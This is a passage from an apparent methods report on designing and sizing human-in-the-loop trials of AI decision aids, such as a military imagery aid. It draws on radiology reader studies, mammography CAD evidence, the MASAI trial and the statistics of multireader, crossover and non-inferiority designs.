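These scores depend on how readily the analyst says "military". To separate this from her skill, researchers also ask her to rate how sure she is that each vehicle is military, for example from 0 to 100. They can then calculate her sensitivity and specificity at every possible cut-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots her sensitivity against her false alarm rate at these cut-offs. The area under it, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen military vehicle gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen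 civilian one, which is 0.5 for guessing. If she rates two military vehicles 80 and 40 and three civilian ones 60, 30 and 10, the military vehicle has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so her AUC is 0.83.

An aid that merely makes analysts more willing to say "military" raises sensitivity, lowers specificity and leaves the AUC about the same. The AUC is therefore good for identifying aids that change analysts' caution but not their skill. But it also covers cut-offs that nobody would use, and an analyst's ratings can improve without changing her decisions. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* reports a modest rise in AUC and faster reading with an aid, but no significant change in diagnostic accuracy.

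The FDA recommends an ROC measure as part of the primary analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. A military service should probably reverse this order, because a commander acts on the analyst's report and never sees her ratings.

### From the analysts in the trial to other analysts

A service wants to know how the aid will affect other analysts working with other footage. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes the standard way to account for differences among both readers and cases, a model by the statisticians Obuchowski and Rockette. It treats each reader's score in each condition as the sum of an overall average, the effect of the aid, the reader's general ability, her personal response to the aid, and an error that depends on which cases were in the set.

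Under this model, the average difference between the aided and unaided scores of *r* readers has the variance

(2/r) [σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

The terms mean the following:

- σ²TR is the variance of readers' personal responses to the aid. It is large if the aid helps some analysts a lot and others hardly at all.
- σ²ε is the variance of the error in one reader's score in one condition. Her score would change somewhat if she judged a different set of vehicles.
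- Cov1 is the covariance between the errors of the same reader with and without the aid. If the set happens to be easy for her, both of her scores rise, and this shared luck cancels when testers subtract one from the other.
- Cov2 is the covariance between the errors of two readers in the same condition.
- Cov3 is the covariance between the errors of two readers in different conditions.

One reader's difference has variance 2(σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov1), and the differences of any two readers have covariance 2(Cov2 − Cov3). Averaging over *r* readers gives the expression above. General ability cancels because the study compares each reader with herself.

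The gap between Cov2 and Cov3 matters most for planning. If the footage happens to contain many trucks that the AI labels well, every analyst's aided score goes up while their unaided scores don't, so the aid looks better than it is. Recruiting more analysts can't correct this, because the same footage would raise their aided scores too.

This example uses σ²TR = 0.0004, σ²ε = 0.0015, and covariances of 0.0006, 0.0005 and 0.0004. With 8 analysts, the bracket is 0.0013 + 7 × 0.0001, or 0.0020. Multiplying by 2/8 gives a variance of 0.0005, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.022. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that doubling the number of cases halves the error variance and the three covariances.

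| Analysts | Standard error | Standard error with twice as many cases |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| 16 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Unlimited | 0.014 | 0.010 |

Doubling the number of analysts from 8 to 16 helps less here than doubling the footage. If the score is accuracy, with a standard error of 0.022, the true gain behind a measured gain of 5 percentage points could plausibly be anything from about half a point to more than 9.

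Testers also have to say which population their result covers. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as "fixed", which means the result applies only to those people. Using data from five radiologists and 114 patients, they estimate how many cases a similar study would need to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05. For conclusions about readers in general, it would need 170 cases with six readers, 213 with five, and more than 2,000 with three. Treating the readers as fixed reduces these numbers considerably, so a program office with three analysts would be tempted to do it.

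### What the FDA asks of a reading aid

The FDA approved ImageChecker, an aid that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, in June 1998. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, it was meant to give radiologists a second look after their own reading. The federal rule that now covers such aids, reproduced in *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* by the consultancy Innolitics, requires test results to show that the device "improves reader performance" among its intended patients.

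This rule makes human augmentation a condition of sale, and Manual 5000.101 has no comparable requirement. The rule doesn't require synergy, and it allows standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, "as applicable". The FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends an MRMC design. It also recommends that, before starting, companies fix the hypothesis, the success criteria, the numbers of readers and cases, and the analysis, and show the agency the plan.

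Test cases with known answers are expensive, so companies want to reuse them. The FDA discourages this for new or retrained software because the software may become tuned to those cases. A company that still reuses cases should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often each one appears, keep developers away from them and log every use. Military testers could adopt these rules almost unchanged for footage of vehicles whose identity they know.

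In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that one reason was the agency's experience with a single product code. Over several years, the agency had put on hold every application it eventually cleared under that code, each time partly because of deficiencies in the test methods or results. Many of the applicants had already won authorization for an earlier product. If experienced companies with a strong interest in passing still submit weak trials, a military program office running its first joint trial will probably produce a weak one too.

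The petition had also argued that radiologists would easily notice if a change made an aid less safe or effective. The FDA replied that a radiologist often doesn't know the true answer until a wrong one has done harm.

### Why the early mammography aids disappointed

MammoReader, a rival to ImageChecker, won approval in January 2002. The FDA's summary of the evidence, copied in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, shows that little of it concerned radiologists using the software. The main study covered 327 women with cancer whose previous mammogram a radiologist had read as negative. Three radiologists reviewed each earlier film alongside the later films and reports, and judged whether the cancer was visible and would justify more tests if something drew their attention to it. By their judgments, the software had marked a cancer worth acting on in about 23 percent of the earlier films.

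That figure comes from measuring the software and assuming how the reader would respond. A radiologist doesn't know which mark is the cancer, and MammoReader made an average of more than three false marks on each healthy woman's films. In a separate test, ten radiologists read ordinary screening films with and without the marks. They would have recalled 18.1 percent of the women for more tests with the aid and 15.1 percent without it.

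A true reader study of this kind of software also gives reason for caution. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without the aid. The cases included 31 cancers found between screenings. With the aid, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1 percent of readings, up from 32.2, but they also recalled 23.9 percent of women without cancer, up from 16.9. That is about two false recalls for each extra cancer in a set where a quarter of the women had cancer. If five in a thousand had it, as in ordinary screening, the same changes would mean about half an extra cancer and about 70 false recalls per thousand women, or roughly 140 false recalls for each extra cancer.

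Joshua Fenton and colleagues then studied computer-aided detection in practice, using 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted it during that time. Its use raised recalls by 32 percent and biopsies by 20 percent, with no clear effect on the early detection of cancer, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). Specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, according to NEJM Clinician. The rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant, and overall accuracy was significantly lower with the aid, according to Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*.

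Fenton's team estimated 156 false recalls for each additional woman diagnosed because of the software, close to the 140 implied by the reader study. The match must be partly luck, because the reader study used unusually difficult cancers. Still, anyone who adjusted the laboratory data to a realistic share of cancers would have had fair warning of the false recalls.

Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, raised its payments for computer-aided detection in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74 percent of Medicare screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with the aid and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with the aid and 87.3 percent without it, while specificity was 91.6 percent with it and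 91.4 percent without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the aid made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3 percent with it and 89.6 percent without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup but offer a plausible explanation. The software doesn't mark every cancer, and radiologists in an earlier reader study were less likely to act on some visible cancers if the software had left them unmarked.

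Neither study randomly assigned the aid, so facilities that used it may have differed from the rest in other ways. But both found no clear benefit, and a 2011 follow-up mentioned in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* also found lower specificity and no gain in sensitivity.

Lehman and colleagues blame the gap between laboratory and clinical results mostly on false marks. Even on an optimistic view, the software would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per thousand women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Each mark is worth examining closely in a laboratory set full of cancers, but radiologists in a clinic learn that almost every mark is false. A unit watching an ordinary town where one vehicle in a hundred is military would learn the same about its alerts.

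### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that a modern aid can help in practice comes from Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also gave the radiologists support in detecting cancers.

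Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
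| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The primary outcome was interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between screenings, including any that the earlier screening missed. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20 percent, so the AI procedure would pass only if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of its interval cancer rate to the control group's was below 1.2. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure passed narrowly. The trial didn't show that it reduces interval cancers, since a ratio of 1 lies well inside the interval.

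The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. However, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per thousand women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per thousand. Some of the extra cancers may therefore be slow-growing ones that would not have caused trouble before the next screening. The European panel takes a more favorable view because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, so finding them early could well help the women.

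MASAI doesn't contradict the American studies. Its software was newer, it compared the AI procedure with two radiologists instead of one, and it used the AI to decide how much human attention each case got. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much from the help with detection. Its radiologists also had a specificity of 98.5 percent without AI, against 91.4 percent in the American data, so a hospital with different practices might get different results.

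MASAI is a good model for how a military service could run acceptance tests on a crew and its procedures together. The researchers fixed the margin in advance, compared the whole new procedure with the whole old one, and counted the misses that mattered. They needed more than 100,000 women because those misses are rare, and testers would have had the same difficulty with the Patriot shootdowns.

### A reader study for the imagery aid

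A service could test the imagery aid with a fully crossed study like this:

1. The test agency films 48 segments of 20 minutes each, from 48 different flights over an exercise area. The vehicles carry trackers, so testers know what each one is.
2. It selects and trains 20 analysts as the requirement specifies.
3. Each analyst does the task in the requirement for four four-hour shifts, two with the aid and two on the unit's current equipment.
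4. At least four weeks later, she watches the same segments with the two conditions swapped.
5. Testers calculate each analyst's aided and unaided scores, for all vehicles and for military ones alone, and use the Obuchowski-Rockette model to find how precise the average difference is.

That comes to 32 hours of viewing for each analyst and 640 in all. With the variances used above, the standard error for 20 analysts would be 0.018. To show a gain of at least 5 points with 90 percent confidence, the measured gain would have to be a little over 7 points.

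If every operator in one of the Air Force's DASH rounds worked on every problem both with and without a tool, the same analysis could estimate how much the tool would help other officers with other problems.

The requirement for the imagery aid doesn't specify what share of vehicles in the test set should be military. If one in five is military, testers have enough to count, but analysts who see military vehicles that often will probably look harder and report them more readily than they would in images of a quiet town. The FDA calls this context bias. Reweighting the results to a realistic mix doesn't correct for the change in behavior. One remedy is to add a few shifts with hardly any military vehicles and compare the false alarm rates.

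### When the analyst has to search

So far the analyst has classified each vehicle that appears. If she has to find hidden vehicles in a wide scene, ordinary ROC scoring can reward a lucky mistake. Suppose a clip contains one launcher under some trees, and she reports a launcher but points at a barn. A score for the whole clip counts her answer as correct.

Free-response scoring (FROC) avoids this. The analyst marks as many places as she likes and rates her confidence in each. A mark counts as a find only if it falls on a real target, and testers plot the share of targets found against the average number of false marks per clip. A related method, LROC, also accounts for location.

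Suppose 50 clips contain 20 launchers. Without the aid, an analyst finds 12 launchers and makes 10 false marks, or 0.2 per clip. With the aid, she finds 15 launchers and makes 25 false marks, or 0.5 per clip. She may be better at finding launchers, or she may just be marking more places. To find out, testers discard her least confident aided marks until only 10 false ones are left. If the remaining marks include 14 launchers, the aid has helped her tell launchers from other things. If they include only 12, it has mostly made her less selective.

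Before the test, testers must decide how close a mark has to be to the true location to count as correct. The FDA lists several possible rules, such as whether the reader's mark overlaps the true area or whether its center falls inside. For military imagery, the allowed distance should depend on how the mark will be used. A mark 30 meters off may be good enough to send a second drone but dangerous as a target location. For continuous video, false marks per hour make more sense than false marks per clip.

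### Where the comparison with radiology strains

Reader studies can include moving images. The data that Hillis and Schartz use come from a comparison of still and moving MRI scans of the aorta. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, some of the strongest evidence of benefit from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches live video from inside the bowel. A harder problem than movement is that vehicles in the same video are not separate cases the way patients are. An analyst who misidentifies the first truck in a convoy will probably misidentify the rest. Testers should therefore treat each flight as one case, which is why the study above uses 48 flights instead of a few long ones.

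Testers can easily impose time pressure, but it limits what they can measure. An analyst with 20 seconds per vehicle may not have time to rate her confidence, and asking her to would slow her down. Testers could drop the ratings and rely on sensitivity and specificity, or they could collect ratings in a separate session, though the resulting AUC would then measure performance under less time pressure.

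Crews reduce the effective size of a trial. If four analysts produce one report together, the crew counts as one reader, so 20 analysts provide only five readers. With the same variances, the standard error rises from 0.018 to 0.026. Testers can't fix this by regrouping the same 20 people into new crews, because crews that share members aren't independent.

Radiology offers some guidance on combining people and software within a crew. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a case to their joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading. An intelligence unit could use the imagery aid the same way, to reopen cases its analysts had dismissed. The AI would then not influence their first judgments.

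A shortage of qualified operators is harder to solve. Radiology studies typically use 4 to 10 readers, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, and a large country has thousands of radiologists. A service may have only twelve people who can operate a particular sensor, and some of them may be deployed when the second session is due. If eight of the twelve take part, treating them as fixed is defensible because they are most of the people who will use the aid. The result becomes less relevant as those operators leave, and the service should say so when it accepts the product.

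Military testers are also less certain of the truth. In an exercise, trackers show where the vehicles are, but for footage from real operations testers may have to rely on a panel of experts. Suppose the panel is wrong about 5 percent of vehicles, and its errors are independent of the analysts' errors. A team that is right 90 percent of the time would then score 86 percent, and one that is right 80 percent of the time would score 77 percent, so a true gain of 10 points would be measured as 9. The problem is worse if the same decoys fool both the panel and the AI, because analysts then get credit for following the AI's mistakes. And if testers know the truth only for vehicles that troops inspected after a report, missed vehicles aren't counted and sensitivity looks nearly perfect.

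Cancer registries recorded who developed the disease within a year, so Lehman and colleagues could show that the mammography aids weren't working. Few military units will have a comparable record of what each vehicle turned out to be. A service therefore can't count on discovering after fielding that an aid is useless, so the trial before fielding matters more than it does in medicine.

The comparison between radiology and military testing is weakest where the enemy can adapt. Tumors don't change in response to the software used to detect them, so this year's mammograms are a fair guide to next year's. But an enemy who learns that the AI overlooks trucks under a certain kind of netting will start using that netting. The Obuchowski-Rockette formula accounts for random variation in which cases were sampled, but it assumes that future cases come from the same population. Adding more footage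 from before the enemy adapted makes the result more precise, but no more relevant to what the AI will face afterward.

Testers can prepare for some of this by giving a separate team the aid for a few weeks to look for ways to hide vehicles. The analysts then work on footage of the team's best tricks, and testers report that score separately from the main result. If analysts find fewer of these vehicles with the aid than without it, the difference shows how many more vehicles the service could miss by using the aid once the enemy adapts. The team won't think of everything, and a real enemy will have longer to try.

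## How many operators and trials are enough

The reader study outlined for the imagery aid uses 20 analysts. A program office might ask why eight wouldn't be enough if each judged more vehicles. Eight analysts who judge 60 vehicles each make 480 decisions, but testers learn much less from those than from 480 decisions by 480 different analysts.

### Why decisions by one operator count for less

An analyst with a good eye for army trucks will be right about most of those she sees, and one who misunderstood the training will repeat the same mistake, so decisions by the same analyst tend to resemble each other. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients grouped in clinics. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the usual correction, known as the design effect:

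design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of decisions per operator, and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same operator, which equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between operators. ρ is 0 if all operators are equally accurate and 1 if each operator is either always right or always wrong. Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent decisions.

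Suppose analysts using the aid are right 85 percent of the time, and the correlation between decisions by the same analyst, ρ, is 0.1. If eight analysts make 60 decisions each, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.1, or 6.9, so their 480 decisions provide about as much information as 70 independent ones.

| Analysts | Decisions each | Total decisions | Effective decisions | 95% interval around 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
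| 8 | 60 | 480 | 70 | ±8.4 points |
| 8 | 120 | 960 | 74 | ±8.1 points |
| 16 | 60 | 960 | 139 | ±5.9 points |
| 48 | 10 | 480 | 253 | ±4.4 points |

Testers who treated the 480 decisions as independent would report an interval of ±3.2 points. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* warns that this mistake generally makes intervals too narrow. Even ±8.4 is slightly too narrow, because testers have only eight people from whom to estimate how much analysts vary. Allowing for that widens the interval to about ±10.

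Doubling each analyst's work adds only four effective decisions, while doubling the number of analysts adds about 70. Eight analysts can't provide the equivalent of more than 80 independent decisions, however long they work, because each contributes at most 1/ρ, or 10. Using 48 analysts for 10 vehicles each would be much more informative, but the service would have to train all 48.

Nobody knows the right ρ in advance. At 85 percent accuracy, a ρ of 0.1 means that analysts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of analysts fall between 74 and 96 percent. Trained analysts may well be more alike than that. If ρ were 0.04, the 480 decisions would give as much information as 143 independent ones, and the interval would be ±5.9 percentage points.

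The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) recommends small preliminary tests to estimate this kind of variation before setting the size of the main test. A rehearsal with a dozen analysts would give at least a rough estimate. Medical researchers also publish their estimates for others to use. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*, for example, lists correlations for 39 characteristics. The Pentagon could publish a similar list from past operational tests so that program offices wouldn't have to guess.

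### The two risks

If a service fields an aid only when a trial shows that it is good enough, the trial's confidence level limits the risk of fielding a bad aid, and its statistical power limits the risk of rejecting a good one. With 80 percent power, the service will reject one good aid in five.

Navy testers usually aim for 80 percent confidence and 80 percent power, according to the *OT Statistical Test Design and Analysis Handbook* (2020) from OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test agency. The handbook recommends a stricter confidence level if a false positive would have serious consequences. These targets mainly apply to tests of whether a condition, such as darkness, affects performance, where a false positive means wrongly concluding that it does. In an acceptance trial, 80 percent confidence would allow an unacceptable aid to pass up to one time in five. A program office should decide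 whether it can accept that risk before adopting the Navy's figure.

The test plan for the Longbow Apache attack helicopter aimed to detect a 10-point improvement over the older Apache in the chance of hitting a target, with 90 percent confidence and 90 percent power. This took about 325 firing opportunities for each aircraft. The National Research Council called the plan typical of the best practice at the time, but the calculation treated every opportunity as independent. If each crew had 20 opportunities and the correlation between outcomes from the same crew (ρ) was 0.1, the 325 opportunities would provide as much information as about 112 independent ones.

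Who has the burden of proof also matters a great deal. When a system must meet a threshold, DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), a memorandum from the Pentagon's operational test director, requires testers to assume that the system is failing unless the result is significantly above the threshold.

When a product must be shown to meet the standard, a good one is more likely to fail a small trial than a large one. The National Research Council gives an example in which a test must show, with 80 percent confidence, that a system succeeds at least 81 percent of the time. In a test of eight trials, all eight must succeed, and a system needs a true success rate of about 97 percent to have a 79 percent chance of passing. In a test of 400 trials, 332 successes are enough, and a system with a true success rate of about 84 percent has roughly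 the same chance of passing. A company with a good product therefore has reason to want a large trial.

### Sizing a non-inferiority trial

Suppose a service is buying an aid mainly for speed and wants to show that it doesn't make analysts much less accurate. It sets a non-inferiority margin of 5 points, using the kind of reasoning about harm described earlier. It accepts a 5 percent chance of passing an aid that is truly 5 points worse, and it wants an 80 percent chance of passing one that makes no difference. If one group of analysts uses the aid and a separate group doesn't, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is

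n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / margin²

Here *p* is the analysts' accuracy, z₁ is 1.645 for the 5 percent risk and z₂ is 0.842 for 80 percent power. At 85 percent accuracy, *n* is about 630. With a design effect of 6.9, the service needs about 4,350 decisions in each group. If each analyst makes 60 decisions, the service needs 73 analysts with the aid and another 73 without it. With only eight analysts in each group, an aid that made no difference would pass about one time in five.

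A service can reduce these numbers by accepting more risk:

| Chance of passing an aid that is 5 points worse | Chance of rejecting an aid that makes no difference | Independent decisions per group | Actual decisions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 290 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 20% | 460 | 3,170 |
| 5% | 20% | 630 | 4,350 |
| 5% | 10% | 870 | 6,030 |

The width of the margin matters more, because halving it quadruples the number of decisions needed. The imagery aid's requirement allows the share of military vehicles found to fall by only 2 percentage points. Suppose unaided analysts find 75 percent of them. At the requirement's 90 percent confidence and with 80 percent power, an aid that made no difference would need about 4,200 independent decisions on military vehicles in each group to pass. If the aid raised the share to 80 percent, about 320 per group would be enough, because its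 true result would be 7 points above the limit instead of 2.

A narrow margin is therefore practical mainly for an aid that is expected to clearly beat the baseline. An aid that only matches the baseline will usually fail any trial a service can afford. The program office may accept that outcome, but it should know this before writing a margin of 2 into the contract.

### What a crossover saves

In a crossover, as in the radiology studies, each analyst works both with and without the aid, so most of the effect of her general ability cancels out. The DOT&E memorandum recommends this kind of matching for comparing systems. The remaining uncertainty comes from luck in individual decisions and from differences in how much the aid helps each person.

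Let *r* be the correlation between analysts' true accuracy with the aid and without it. It is close to 1 if the aid shifts everyone by the same amount, and lower if it helps some analysts and distracts others. If analysts vary equally in both conditions, the number of analysts needed is

n × [(1 − ρ)/m + ρ(1 − r)]

where *n* is the 630 from before and *m* is now the number of decisions in each condition. With 60 decisions in each:

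| Design | Analysts | Total decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 146 | 8,760 |
| Crossover, r = 0 | 73 | 8,760 |
| Crossover, r = 0.5 | 41 | 4,920 |
| Crossover, r = 0.8 | 23 | 2,760 |
| Crossover, r = 1 | 10 | 1,200 |

The smaller trials need one or two more analysts than the table gives, again because testers must estimate the variation from few people. Unlike the radiology model, the calculation also leaves out chance differences in the footage testers choose.

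Even the worst crossover halves the number of people needed, and a good one cuts it by more than 90%. Longer sessions also help more in a crossover. If *r* is 0.8, doubling the decisions in each condition to 120 reduces the number of analysts from 23 to 18. So the 20 analysts in the imagery requirement are about right for a 5-point margin if the guesses about ρ and *r* are correct. The rehearsal can test both guesses if the analysts work both with and without the aid.

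### Rare, grave errors

A crossover design helps little with errors that almost never happen. Suppose a service wants 95 percent confidence that a crew attacks a friendly aircraft in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing *n* independent engagements without an error would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 engagements. The crew therefore has to complete about 3,000 engagements without an error. If one error occurs, the total needed rises to about 4,740.

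A crew with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has about a 26 percent chance of making at least one error in 3,000 engagements and failing the test. To show that a crew's error rate is no higher than that of the Patriot shootdowns, about 1 in 20,000 friendly flights, testers would need 60,000 error-free cases.

These figures also assume that the errors are independent, and grave errors may come mostly from a few people. Suppose one operator in ten has a dangerous misunderstanding of the aid. A group of eight operators would include no such person 43 percent of the time, and could then complete 3,000 engagements without an error. To be 95 percent sure of including at least one such person, testers need 29 operators.

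Testers can partly solve this problem by staging the dangerous situation, as they could have done with Patriot. If 60 different operators each face a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder and none of them fires, the service can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of such operators would fire. If this situation arises in 1 engagement in 100, the overall rate of shootdowns from this cause would be under 1 in 2,000 engagements. Someone has to defend the 1 in 100 assumption, and the result doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to stage. Still, a service could manage 60 staged cases.

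### Designed experiments

Testers can also learn more from the same number of sessions by planning which conditions go together. Suppose they want to know how the aid, darkness and heavy traffic each affect analysts' scores, and they have 16 sessions. In a factorial design, they run each of the eight combinations twice. Each factor is then present in eight sessions and absent in the other eight, so every session counts toward all three comparisons. If they instead changed one factor at a time from a standard condition, they would need 32 sessions for the same precision and couldn't tell whether the aid helps more at night than by day.

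Testers can't switch darkness on and off between sessions. The OPTEVFOR handbook calls such conditions "hard to change" and suggests grouping runs by condition, for example three in the late afternoon and three after dark. Grouping leaves much less statistical power to detect the effect of darkness itself, often below 50 percent. Testers can still measure well whether darkness changes the effect of something easy to switch, such as the aid, and that usually matters more for an acceptance decision. Recorded footage largely removes this difficulty, since testers can show night images at any time of day.

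The operators' experience can also be one of the planned conditions. Freeman, Avery and Wojton (2017) note in *Users Are Part of the System* that tests of software-heavy systems often have to cover engineering and human factors at the same time.

The DOT&E memorandum criticizes testers who size a test by calculating its power for one overall average. That calculation depends on the number of test points but not on the conditions they cover, so a trial held entirely in good weather looks as strong as one that covers realistic conditions. The memorandum makes an exception for thresholds that a system must meet, so a joint acceptance criterion needs power calculations for both the overall average and individual conditions. A trial might have enough analysts to show an average of 88 percent but far too few night vehicles to show 75 percent at night.

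OPTEVFOR adds that right-or-wrong measures can need five to ten times as much data as continuous ones, such as the distance at which a sensor detects a target. It therefore prefers continuous measures where possible. For the imagery aid, testers could record how long analysts take to make a correct report. But a commander also needs to know how often the reports are right, so the service still needs a right-or-wrong measure.

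### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model is the standard way to analyze grouped results like these. It estimates the average effect of the aid and how much operators differ around that average. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* (Medlin, Haman and colleagues, 2019) recommends such models for operational tests. Mobility Engineering Technology's summary of the paper describes a test of a drone's radar over six days. Sea and weather conditions make results from the same day resemble each other, so the model gives each day its own deviation from the overall average. In a joint trial, the model gives each analyst her own deviation from the average and her own response to the aid, as in the radiology model.

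The summary's claim that accounting for groups produces smaller uncertainties is often true for a comparison within groups, as in a crossover. For the analysts' average score, accounting for groups usually widens the interval, as the change from ±3.2 to ±8.4 shows. Eight analysts are also too few to give a good estimate of how much analysts vary, and a statistical model can't make up for that.

Researchers can use the same kind of model to choose the size of a trial. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a mixed-effects model to data from a 57-person pilot and used it to simulate experiments with up to 500 participants. The simulated experiments with 300 participants detected the expected effects more than 80 percent of the time, so the researchers set 300 as their target. An imagery program could run a similar simulation on its rehearsal data instead of relying on a formula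 and a guess at ρ.

### Using earlier data

By the time of an acceptance trial, a program usually has results from developmental testing. Bayesian methods let testers combine those results with data from the trial. Testers start with a prior, which describes what is plausible before the trial, and update it with the new data. Freeman and Kerr (2023), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, describe ways to do this with published data on the Army's Stryker vehicles. Testers can fit one model to all the data, give the earlier data a fixed lower weight, or estimate that weight partly from the data. A follow-up report, *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), describes software that helps testers apply such methods.

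Suppose the imagery program's rehearsal yielded the equivalent of 100 independent decisions, 88 of them right. The screen has changed since then, so testers count each as 0.3 of a decision, which leaves 30. The acceptance trial adds the equivalent of 70 independent decisions, 85 percent of them right. The combined 100 decisions have an accuracy of about 86 percent, with an interval of ±6.8 points, compared with ±8.4 for the trial alone.

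The discount is a judgment, and a program office that needs a pass will be tempted to choose one that makes passing easier. Testers should fix the discount before the trial and also publish the result without the earlier data. They should also be careful about which estimates they use the earlier data for. Thousands of test images can improve the estimate of how often the AI is right, but they don't show how often analysts correct its errors or replace its correct labels with wrong ones. In a small trial, most of the uncertainty comes from the analysts.

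### Stopping early

A sequential trial lets testers look at the results partway through and stop if the answer is already clear. According to the National Research Council, it needs fewer test events on average than a trial of fixed size for the same confidence and power. The council gives the example of running 40 test events, evaluating them, and running another 40 only if necessary. The main obstacle is that someone has to analyze the first half quickly, while the soldiers and the range are still available.

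Testers have to write the stopping rule beforehand and use a stricter pass mark each time they check the results. If they apply the ordinary 90 percent standard after 40 events and again after 80, an unacceptable aid has two chances to pass by luck, and its chance of passing rises from 10 percent to about 15. Stopping early because an aid is clearly failing does not add to this risk and saves just as much money. For the imagery aid, the natural time to check is after the first ten analysts have finished both conditions.

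### Operators in published military trials

Published military trials of aids are scarce, and most are much smaller than these calculations require. *A Multi-Method Approach to Evaluating Human-System Interactions during Operational Testing* (Thomas, Wojton and colleagues, 2017) describes an operational test in which ten attack helicopter pilots looked for threats with and without a detection aid. Without the aid, the pilots took significantly longer to detect the first threat when there were few threats than when there were many, but the testers found no such difference when the pilots used the aid. Ten pilots may be enough to reveal a large difference in detection time, but they are too few to show that there is no difference, and probably far too few to compare error rates.

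The live-fire study of combat identification mentioned earlier had twelve soldiers. The West Point experiment had 236 cadets, enough for fairly precise averages, but they were answering a short survey. *Case Study* describes a larger realistic effort to test a command system for British air defense. Each test needed up to 28 operators to make the operations room realistic, although the researchers observed only five participants at a time. The work took four person-years. For a joint result, each roomful of people would count as one crew.

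*A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024), a civilian experiment with 25 participants, compared two ways for a person and an artificial agent to communicate. The researchers calculated afterwards that a sample of that size would clearly confirm a reduction in errors on the harder task only 41 percent of the time. It would confirm an improvement in how efficient participants felt the work was 90 percent of the time. A program office that runs a trial with few analysts may likewise learn what they liked with more certainty than how often they were wrong.

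### The cost objection

The usual objection to joint trials is that they cost too much. For the imagery aid, 20 analysts would each spend 32 hours on the trial and 16 on training, a total of 960 hours, or $96,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Filming 48 flights over vehicles with trackers would probably cost more. The analysts' units would also have to do without them during the trial and training, a loss that no budget shows. Expertise is also scarce. In 2015 only 1 percent of professional and technical staff at the operational test agencies had a degree in psychology, according to Thomas and colleagues.

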